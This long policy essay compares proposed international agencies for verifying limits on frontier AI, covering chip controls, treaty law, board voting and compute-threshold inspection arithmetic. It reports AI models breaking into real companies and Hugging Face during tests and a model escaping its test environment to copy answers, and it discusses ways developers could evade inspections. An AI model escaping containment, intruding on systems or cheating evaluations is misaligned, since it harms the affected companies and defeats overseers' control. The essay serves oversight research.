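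Much of today's AI could continue. People could keep using existing models, including open-weight ones. Companies could still own data centres, and factories could still make chips under supervision. The technical staff could exempt projects such as self-driving cars and medical technology. But owners would have to switch off any group of chips whose activity inspectors couldn't reliably check, so how much AI remained in use would depend on how good the inspectors' tools were.

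Members would share rather little. Their requests to buy chips would be approved by default, while those of non-members would be refused by default. Even members would need the council's consent to obtain chip-making equipment, because chips age within a few years but a country with a factory could leave the treaty and keep producing them. Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure as a possible inducement, but the offer to a poor country is mainly permission to buy chips. The treaty would rely more on sanctions and, as a last resort, on disrupting forbidden projects.

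Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would give up some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also acknowledge that inspections might expose secrets and that governments could abuse the power to monitor computers and researchers. But they think an unregulated race would concentrate power more dangerously, in the hands of whoever won it.

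Whether a halt justifies these drawbacks depends on how likely disaster is and whether a milder measure would prevent it. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task. These figures are opinions, and most respondents gave lower ones. A milder alternative is a short pause in which AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem, and that researchers could not trust more capable ones to try.

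Scher and colleagues chose to restrict training and leave most use alone, but events have weakened that part of the plan. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model is dangerous to run, governments would have to control its use too. That would require much more intrusive inspection. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 probably could not have caused a catastrophe, but governments signing a halt now would have to decide whether people could keep running them.

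The draft also lacks the backing of any government. Scher and colleagues say that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The incident-alert channel on the two governments' agenda would be one such measure.

### A universal body under the United Nations

A body open to every state would address the complaint that a few rich countries had written the rules. The UN Secretary-General, the Pope and others called for an "IAEA for AI" in mid-2023, but Belfield says nobody offered a substantive plan at the time.

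*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) contains an earlier and more detailed version. It proposes an organisation, created by treaty, that would begin as a place to discuss AI policy and take on regulation as support grew. It favours a body that can make binding rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions. But it concedes that states will not agree to one until they know what the organisation is for, who belongs to it and which issues it should regulate, three questions governments still disagree on six years later.

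Supporters of red lines have tried to settle what an AI agency should be for. In September 2025, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for an international agreement on things AI must never do, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. They wanted it in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, but did not say where the lines should be. An earlier statement, which many of them had also signed, proposed bans on AI that copies itself without human control, seeks power, launches cyberattacks on its own or deliberately does badly in tests. Senior Chinese scientists signed both statements, so agreement between Chinese and Western experts is possible.

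The most concrete ideas for sharing benefits through a worldwide body came from France. Belfield reports that Anne Bouverot, who led the French AI summit, supported a World AI Organization that would set binding standards and rules for auditing. She also wanted a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. The fund would be about five times the IAEA's funding target for technical cooperation, but less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of dollars that Belfield expects a leading data centre to cost by 2030.

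American opposition is the main obstacle to a universal body. In its AI Action Plan, quoted by Transformer, the Trump administration complains that too many international efforts have promoted "burdensome regulations" or come under the influence of Chinese companies. Without the United States, a universal body could hold meetings and publish evidence, but it could not inspect most of the leading developers.

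Some researchers conclude that neither a treaty nor a new institution is feasible soon. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes their alternative of strengthening the existing mix of UN bodies, G7 and BRICS meetings, standards organisations, safety institutes and summits. This would cost little and could start at once. It could improve standards and information sharing, but verification would have to come later.

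### A registry of containment failures

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter calling for a much narrower body. CNA reports that the signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. The letter had 499 signatories by 19 October, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

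The signatories are concerned with AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes their three recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, test or use such models should adopt strong containment immediately, and should begin by "air gapping" them, which means cutting them off from outside networks.
- An international body, set up in consultation with governments and experts, should standardise safer ways to give the models outside access.
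- Organisations should have to report containment failures to the body, which would record them and eventually make them public.

The incidents behind the letter make a good case for compulsory reporting. InfoCom reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its Claude models had broken into real companies. A testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet by mistake. Two of the companies learned of the break-ins from Anthropic, and might never have known if it had not searched its records or had kept quiet.

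The failures also involved a Chinese model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got round the restrictions of a test environment based on a British government framework and copied the answers from a public website. A registry that covered only the United States and its allies could not require Moonshot to report the incident.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. CNA reports that he thinks the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and are little evidence about threats to humanity's existence. The signatories concede part of this. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them describing some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". But if bad engineering caused the incidents, shared engineering standards are a sensible remedy, and a government can support them without taking a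 view on human extinction.

Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist and signatory, compares the proposed body to the system for studying air accidents, in which the whole industry learns from each crash. He adds that countries can cooperate on reports without adopting the same regulations, according to Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026), an Arabic news report. The comparison is slightly too favorable to AI, because a developer may be the only one who knows that its model escaped, while a crashed aircraft is difficult to hide.

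The signatories want independent oversight and consider voluntary commitments inadequate, but the letter gives the body no legal power over any company. Governments would have to grant that power, and some see no need to. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that month that the EU's existing AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI, according to CNA. In September, Canada's AI minister and his G7 counterparts discussed a board to assess AI models, Arab48 reports. Such a board would be closer to an allied club.

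### The designs side by side

| Design | What it limits | Who joins | Who inspects | What members share | What keeps members in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied chip club (O'Keefe, Belfield) | Unsafe frontier AI, and exports of advanced chips | The United States and allies, then other states that comply; China probably outside | Agency experts, other members and national intelligence services | Access to AI, computing and skills, possibly cash | Fear of losing advanced chips |
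| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Civilian AI that falls short of common standards | States whose oversight passes | National regulators check companies, and the organisation checks the regulators | Access to one another's markets | Import bans |
| Halt (Scher and colleagues) | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | American and Chinese inspectors and a joint technical body | Use of existing AI, and permission to buy chips | Loss of chips, sanctions, and disruption of forbidden projects |
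| Universal UN body | Undecided; red lines are one proposal | All states | Undecided | Proposed funds for computing and public-interest AI | Treaty duties, with no agreed penalty |
| Containment registry (scientists' letter) | Outside access for models that can carry out cyberattacks | Developers and testers, with governments consulted | Independent overseers, not yet specified | Reports of failures, and methods of containment | Nothing until governments make reporting compulsory |

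The allied club depends most on continued control of advanced chips. Belfield wrote in 2024 that a Chinese supply chain free of foreign technology was years, if not decades, away. A year later, Scher and colleagues noted that China's emerging industry already produced some notable AI chips. Such chips could weaken the club even if they didn't match the best American ones. A country that could get chips good enough for its hospitals and banks, without accepting inspections, would have little reason to fear exclusion. Exports of Chinese AI chips to third countries would be the clearest sign that this was happening.

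Certification works only if enough large economies take part to make exclusion painful. If the United States stayed out, members would have to turn away American goods made with American AI, and few governments would do that for long. The European Union is the most plausible place to start because it already has binding rules and a large market.

The halt is designed to work without trust between Washington and Beijing, which is why both countries have inspectors, vetoes and spies. But it does require both governments to believe that superintelligence would threaten them even if they built it first. A leader who expects to win the race and control the result has no reason to sign, however good the inspections are.

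A universal body with real powers depends on American consent, and the United States has openly opposed one. The registry requires the least from governments, since they need not agree on how large the danger is or who should lead. But it depends on developers noticing and admitting their own failures. A government could test whether they do by making reports compulsory at home and then checking a sample of developers' test records for unreported incidents.

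## Giving an agency legal authority, members and money

None of these designs works until governments give it legal authority. Foreign officials can't enter a data centre unless the host government agrees or, in rare cases, the UN Security Council orders it to admit them. Governments could create this right of entry in five ways, which differ in how long they take and whether they could cover the United States and China.

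### Where a right to inspect can come from

An agency's legal authority is strongest when a treaty contains its inspection rights. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the convention with four other security agreements and notes that the OPCW can send inspectors to any member to look for banned production. But governments spent more than a decade negotiating the convention before opening it for signature in January 1993, and it did not take effect until April 1997. In the United States, a treaty also needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present.

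A treaty achieves much less without inspectors. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 but ran a secret weapons programme that defectors eventually exposed. The convention's members have never agreed on how to verify compliance. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected one proposal out of concern for proprietary information. AI companies would raise the same objection.

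A state joins the IAEA by ratifying its Statute, but inspectors get their access from a separate safeguards agreement with that state. The Statute took effect nine months after it opened for signature, and the agency could hire staff and write standards while governments argued about inspection. The drawback is that states can enjoy membership for years before they admit inspectors. An AI agency could reduce this problem by withholding benefits until a member's inspection agreement is in force, as the IAEA does with its uranium bank.

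A majority of the UN General Assembly could create an AI body within months, even if the United States objected. But the Assembly can only recommend that states accept inspections, so the body could visit only the countries that invited it. The UN Secretary-General has had a similarly limited mandate from the Assembly since 1987 to investigate reports of chemical or biological attacks. Syria's government asked for an investigation in March 2013, then argued with the UN about where the team could go, and the inspectors did not arrive until August.

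The Security Council can bind every UN member. After the 1991 Gulf War, it ordered Iraq to accept inspectors at any site they chose. In 2004, Resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. Since the United States and China both have vetoes, the Council could not impose inspections on either. Once those two had accepted a rule, the Council could extend it to everyone else, but many governments would resent that.

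Governments can also do without binding international law. In 1989 the G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to fight money laundering. Governments write its recommendations into national law, experts from other members assess how well the law works, and the FATF publicly lists countries with serious gaps. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to the standards, partly because banks become wary of customers in a listed country. But the assessors mostly read records and interview people, and they have no right to search a bank. An AI version would suit the certification of national regulators that Trager and colleagues propose, but it would not let foreign inspectors count chips.

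Political commitments are also easy to abandon. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment, and President Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018 without a vote in Congress. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran kept complying at first, as IAEA reports confirmed, but reduced its compliance as American sanctions grew.

### Why every route needs national law

Most frontier developers are private companies, so each member needs a law that makes them declare what they have and admit inspectors, as governments already require of privately owned nuclear plants. The law must also penalize refusal and protect the companies' secrets. Members need such a law whether the requirements come from a Security Council order or a voluntary standard.

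The US Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 is probably the best guide to what an American AI inspection law would look like. When the OPCW wants to visit a private plant, the US government first asks the owner for consent. The owner may refuse for any reason. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government must obtain an administrative warrant, which a federal magistrate issues if the plant falls under the convention and the OPCW selected it by the agreed procedure.

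The Act sets a stricter standard for challenge inspections, which a member demands when it suspects a particular site. If the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. This rule would be awkward for an AI agency, because a rival country might be able to persuade diplomats that a company was hiding a training run but not want to show its intelligence to an American magistrate.

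The president can also refuse any inspection he decides may threaten national security. The convention gives members no such right, and arms-control specialists warned that other countries would copy the exception. The Senate added a condition that no sample may leave the United States for analysis. As of 2024 no member had ever demanded a challenge inspection, so nobody has tested these rules in a crisis.

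A similar exception in an AI law could make the law ineffective, because the same data centre can serve a bank and an army on the same day. A president who wanted to protect an American lead could assign some military work to a training site and close it to inspectors. Congress is unlikely to pass an inspection law without some exclusion of this kind. Negotiators could reduce the problem by requiring each government to state how much computing power it had excluded, so that the others could judge whether the rest was worth inspecting.

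Passing the law also takes time. American chemical companies received their first OPCW inspectors in 2000, three years after the convention took effect. In China, the courts are less likely to cause the delay. The Chinese government has admitted OPCW inspectors for many years, so foreign inspection of Chinese companies has a precedent.

### Boards, votes and ways out

Governments will care who sits on the board, because the board decides when a suspicion becomes an accusation. Existing agreements have different rules for choosing board members.

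| Agreement | Who decides | Voting | What brings it into force | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | Board of 35 states: 13 with advanced nuclear technology, 22 elected for two years | Simple majority on most matters, two-thirds on the budget | 18 ratifications, including three of five named powers | Written notice |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Executive Council of 41 elected states | Two-thirds on matters of substance | 65 ratifications by any states | 90 days' notice |
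| New START (United States and Russia, 2011–2026) | Joint commission | Both must agree | Ratification by both | Three months' notice |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Executive Council of 51 states, once in force | Two-thirds on matters of substance | Ratification by all 44 named states | Six months' notice |

Requiring consensus assures rivals that they can't be outvoted, but it also lets any one member stop the work. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia blocked updates to the export-control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their exports of arms and sensitive technology. Russia also failed to meet the United States in the New START commission after October 2021, and it suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would have the same weakness, because the United States and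 China would each have a veto.

States that lose a majority vote may ignore the decision. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. China and Russia voted against the finding, and either could have blocked it if the board had required consensus.

An AI treaty could copy a voting rule from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it. If inspections instead needed the usual two-thirds approval, 14 members could block one.

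An AI agency would presumably reserve some board seats for the countries with the most computing power, much as the IAEA does for those most advanced in nuclear technology. The ranking of countries by computing power could change faster than members can amend the agency's charter. IAEA members agreed in 1999 to enlarge their board to 43 seats, but 25 years later too few had ratified the change for it to take effect.

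Technical rules go out of date even faster. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok group to its control lists. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack, which was quick for a treaty. At the rate of progress Scher and colleagues cite, the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability would fall about twelvefold in 27 months. An AI treaty should therefore let technical staff set its FLOP threshold and allow the board to overrule them.

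If an AI treaty takes effect once any 65 countries ratify it, it might start without the United States and China and bind mostly countries that have no frontier developer. If the treaty requires those two to ratify, either can keep it from taking effect. The nuclear test-ban treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, can't take effect until 44 listed countries ratify it, and the United States and China are on the list but haven't ratified. A preparatory commission has still built and runs a network of more than 300 monitoring stations, although inspectors can't visit suspected test sites until the treaty is in force. An AI agency could also begin work before its treaty is in force, using satellite images and trade records.

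Withdrawal rules determine how much warning other members get. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it kept the nuclear plants it had built as a member. A 90-day notice period would be useful because a country with 100,000 H100 chips could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run about a month after inspectors left. It would be more useful if chips that a country had bought as a member remained open to inspection after it withdrew.

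### What inspection costs and who pays

In the mid-2020s the IAEA had about 280 inspectors and spent roughly €160 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards, the largest share at about two-fifths. That works out to about €53,000 for each of the 3,000 or so field checks in 2024, including the laboratories, software and analysts behind them.

An AI agency of the same size would be cheap compared with the data centres it inspected. Its yearly cost would be under 0.2% of the price of a $100 billion centre, and Belfield expects the largest to cost several times that by 2030. Recruiting would be harder than raising the money, because the agency would need people who understand frontier training well enough to notice deception. Developers can pay such people far more than an international organisation can.

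Who pays for an agency also affects who has influence over it. The United States provides about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, so one late American payment can disrupt inspections even in countries unconnected to the reason for the delay. Under the chemical convention, countries that declared chemical weapons pay for inspectors to watch the weapons being destroyed. An AI agency could similarly charge a fee for each chip. If members had registered ten million advanced chips, an annual fee of €16 per chip would cover a budget as large as the IAEA's for safeguards. But a fee would give owners another reason not to register their chips.

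### What governments had agreed by late November 2026

Governments and companies made many promises about frontier AI in the autumn of 2026, but none of those promises gave an international body the power to verify anything.

The leaders of Norway and Finland came closest to asking for such an agency. On 21 September they launched a joint call, the text of which appears in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to coordinate standards and share incident reports. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's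 prime minister compared this institution to the IAEA.

Reports differ on how many countries signed the call. The published list names 22 people representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gives 21 countries, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The list remained open to new signatories, but Biometric Update still counted 22 in late November. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the original signatories. The Jakarta Post reported that the leaders wanted binding measures, but the call itself is not binding. It creates no agency, sets no threshold and starts no testing regime, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) explains.

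Singapore, one of the signatories, went further five days later, when its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. In a framework convention, states accept general duties first and add detailed ones in later agreements, as they did on climate change in 1992 and 1997. Biometric Update reports that 58 legislators from 36 countries have asked the General Assembly to open negotiations. The convention is still a proposal, so it creates no duties yet, and nobody has settled whether it would have its own enforcement powers.

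The UN's existing AI bodies advise and discuss. Its scientific panel published a brief on loss of human control on the day of the September call, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* also quotes the panel's warning that current safeguards were "unravelling". The panel can't make a developer hand over data. The General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on AI on 15 December to build support for the next Global Dialogue, in May 2027. The Dialogue can't impose duties or inspect anyone, though governments could use it to gather votes for Singapore's convention.

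The Paris Declaration of 9 November lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Five of the governments, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, had also signed the September call. The other four are France, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta or xAI.

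The companies' clearest promise in Paris was to build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They also promised to disclose known risks. They agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them much room to refuse. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and agreed to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. These are political commitments with no penalty for breaking them, and national authorities and outside evaluators are responsible for checking compliance.

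Three days later, British and Norwegian ministers were more explicit about the status of their own agreement, stating that it "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law" (UK Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The US government preferred to deal with the companies directly. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all of this. The outside audits are a form of verification, but the accord is not law. It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

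The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). On 4 October, Trump announced a federal task force that is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The report, due around the start of February 2027, should give some idea of whether his administration would support a law.

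### What Washington and Beijing have said to each other

The US and Chinese governments held their first AI talks in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). During President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release. These state media accounts of what officials said do not mention inspection or a duty to report any particular kind of incident.

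Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In Xinhua's account, which Rediff also quotes, Xi called for cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither account explains how one side could check that the other was complying. An outsider would find it very hard to tell from a weapon, or even its software, whether an officer had really made the decision.

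Both governments are therefore willing to discuss AI risks, but their stated positions leave little room for an inspectorate. The Jakarta Post reports that Trump has rejected global regulation and vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. China is more comfortable with international institutions and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, but its support for cooperation doesn't mean it would admit foreign inspectors. Bessent also said in November that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. If that policy holds, Washington can't offer the benefit that Belfield thinks would most encourage countries to join an agreement.

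### Why sceptics expect no agreement

Some critics think an AI agency could not do its job even if governments wanted one. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October that verifying a comprehensive ban was practically impossible. He cited the secrecy of advanced work, the number of users and how fast the technology spreads. But Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and release frontier AI. Both views may be right, since Kozyulin is talking about a ban that covers everyone, and a rule for a few very large developers would be much easier to check.

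Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, also cites the dispute over AI's long-term risks, and he doubts that governments agree on the problem. His example is the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, a nonbinding text from 2023. Five countries, including India and Russia, voted against it, and eight, including China, abstained. He would give narrower AI tasks to existing UN bodies. The break-ins of 2026 have weakened his argument a little, because governments can now describe a specific failure they want to prevent. But most of the countries that signed the September call would not have to open laboratories of their own.

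Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objects that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants American and European authorities to use existing anti-hacking laws and EU rules to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. Past treaties suggest he is right about the timing. His remedy is also more compatible with an international agency than he suggests, because the agency would need strong national laws anyway. However, it would not help the American and Chinese governments learn what developers in each other's countries were doing.

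Balakrishnan, who proposed the UN convention, concedes that countries don't trust one another, and he wants to begin with comparable tests and cross-border incident reports. The US–China incident channel is a small trial of that approach. Reporting a serious failure and letting the other side's experts examine the evidence would greatly strengthen the case for a larger agreement. Sceptics would have good reason to keep doubting one if the channel carried only news that was already public.

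## Deciding what must be declared and inspected

The US–China incident channel will be of little use until the two governments agree on what counts as an incident. An inspection treaty has the same problem on a larger scale, because it could require members to declare their chips, data centres, training runs, dangerous capabilities, deployed systems or research. That choice would affect what inspectors could see and how a government could cheat.

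### Chips and data centres

Chips are the simplest thing to declare. An inspector can count them, read their serial numbers and compare both with the manufacturer's sales records. But a count doesn't show what the chips are doing, and it leaves out any that the owner didn't list.

Data centres are easier to find than chips, because their buildings, power lines and cooling equipment are visible in satellite images. But a secret site may still be hard to spot, and developers are getting better at linking several data centres so that they work as one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend relying mainly on chip tracking, since few companies make the chips. A rule that covered only very large sites would miss a developer that spread its work over twenty medium-sized ones. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of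 around 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites.

Any such rule needs a minimum size, or it would cover a university laboratory with a few graphics cards. The draft halt agreement by Scher and colleagues sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members would have to move every larger group of chips into declared facilities within 120 days and update their register at least every 90 days. Chips would count as one group if they were in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits a second joined the machines, or if they worked on the same job.

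### Training runs and compute thresholds

A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a training run triggers a duty. Inspectors can compare the developer's declared total with the site's chips and records. A threshold would miss a small model that turned out to be dangerous, and anything people did with a model after training.

Proposals differ in how much they require of runs above the threshold. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers a US–China rule under which each country would declare in advance any run above an agreed size and let the other monitor it. Each would get warning of the other's progress, and neither would have to stop. The article concedes that a country would have little reason to join if it expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. Under the treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, crossing the threshold would trigger audits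 of the model and of the developer's security and management. National safety institutes could pause the work if they found the risks unacceptable.

The draft halt agreement uses several thresholds:

| Type and size of run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Any training up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| New model, above 10²² and up to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, approval from American and Chinese inspectors, approved methods only |
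| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exemption |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²² and up to 10²³ FLOP | Same as for a new model in the middle band |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The separate limit on further training applies to models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are open-weight, but governments could still forbid large modifications.

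A developer in the middle band would have to show inspectors its code and data and estimate the total FLOP. The technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Chips can do more operations a second with shorter, less precise numbers, so a developer might try to shrink its declared total by choosing a convenient format. To prevent this, the draft counts either the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

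The limit of 16 H100s is meant to fit these thresholds. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A small undeclared cluster could therefore carry out a run that requires a report, but would be impractically slow for a banned one. Scher and colleagues describe the figures as best guesses, and chose 16 partly because smaller clusters would be even harder to find.

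Numerical limits also leave less room for argument about what a treaty means. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, whereas a ban on "excessively large" tests would have led to disputes over which tests were too large.

### How many chips, for how long

Nuclear inspectors plan their visits around the significant quantity and the time a state needs to turn it into bomb components. The AI counterpart to the significant quantity is the computing time needed for one forbidden or undeclared run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 2.9 million H100-days if each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is 40% of its peak 16-bit speed.

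The time available to detect the run depends on how many chips inspectors can't account for.

| H100s unaccounted for | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 29 days |

If inspectors came every 30 days, a developer with 100,000 hidden chips could start a run of 10²⁶ FLOP after one visit and finish it before the next. With 10,000 hidden chips, the same run would take long enough for inspectors to visit nine times before it finished. To give governments two weeks to respond to the 100,000-chip run, the agency would have to detect it within about 15 days.

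Small counting errors matter here, as they do at a plutonium plant. Suppose members own ten million H100-equivalents and the agency's count misses 1% of them. Those 100,000 could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run every month. Inspectors would also have to add up unexplained computing time over many months, rather than start from zero at each visit, because a developer can't store unused chip time but can save a half-trained model and continue training it later, perhaps at another site.

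Monthly visits would be nearly useless at 10²⁴ FLOP because a large data centre could finish a banned run of that size overnight, so the draft halt agreement calls for continuous monitoring on site. Even the 29-day figure may be too high, because 100,000 H100s would need only about 12 days with the 8-bit numbers and higher efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume for small clusters. An agency should probably plan for the fastest method a cheater could plausibly use.

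### Why a fixed threshold wears away

These sums treat 10²⁶ FLOP as a fixed measure of danger, but better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing. If the requirement falls by the same factor each year, the time until it is ten times smaller is:

years = log 10 ÷ log (yearly factor)

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of the yearly factor from 3 to 60. The draft halt agreement, which Barnett co-wrote, relies on the lowest estimate. The table adds a factor of 6 for comparison. Its last two columns are for a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today.

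| Yearly saving | Time until a tenfold saving | FLOP needed two years from now | Time on 16 H100s two years from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 55 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 14 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 2.8 × 10²² | 50 days |

If methods improved at the lowest rate, an agency would have a few years before it needed a much lower threshold. At the highest rate, within two years a cluster small enough to escape declaration could train a model as capable as today's frontier models. An agency can't sensibly be designed for both cases, so it would need to measure for itself how fast methods were improving.

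Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time also depends on its purpose. Belfield says governments intend the 10²⁶ threshold to rise, so that it keeps applying only to a small number of frontier systems. That makes sense if the aim is to supervise the largest developers without burdening the rest. But if the aim is to stop anyone from building a model with a particular dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall as methods improve, so a treaty can't achieve both aims with one threshold.

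Changes in how developers improve models also make training size a weaker guide to risk. One is the growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that this method needs fewer updates between machines, so it is easier to divide among distant sites.

Developers can also get more from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try many answers. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), this sometimes takes as much computing as a small training run, but a training threshold doesn't count it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a reported training-to-inference ratio of about 1 to 4 and predicts that inference will grow further. At that ratio, a rule confined to training would leave out four-fifths of the computing. Barnett's partial answer is that dangerous amounts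 of inference may need large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

A developer can also avoid most of the training. In distillation, a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers and gains much of its ability. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For an open-weight model that took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, 1% is 5 × 10²² FLOP. The draft halt agreement would require approval for fine-tuning of that size but would not ban it.

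Distributed training, in which separate clusters work on one model, would also undermine the cluster limit. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 18 days if they worked as efficiently as chips in one building. They probably wouldn't, but even at a tenth of that efficiency they would finish in six months. The draft treats linked clusters as one, so the operation would be illegal, but inspectors would still have to discover the link. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size limit, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers. Intelligence agencies could also search for such operations. These measures would require the agency to deal with many more people who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

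*Beyond Training* describes an emerging view that training thresholds are useful for initial screening but insufficient on their own. That seems right, at least while the largest runs still produce the most capable models. An agency can use a threshold to choose the few developers it examines first, but it should also have other grounds for examining developers.

### Rules based on what a model can do

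O'Keefe proposes a capability trigger, which imposes a duty when a model can do something dangerous. Because the trigger depends on the danger itself, better algorithms don't weaken it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training this way but settled on limits measured in FLOP, because a model's abilities are hard to predict before training.

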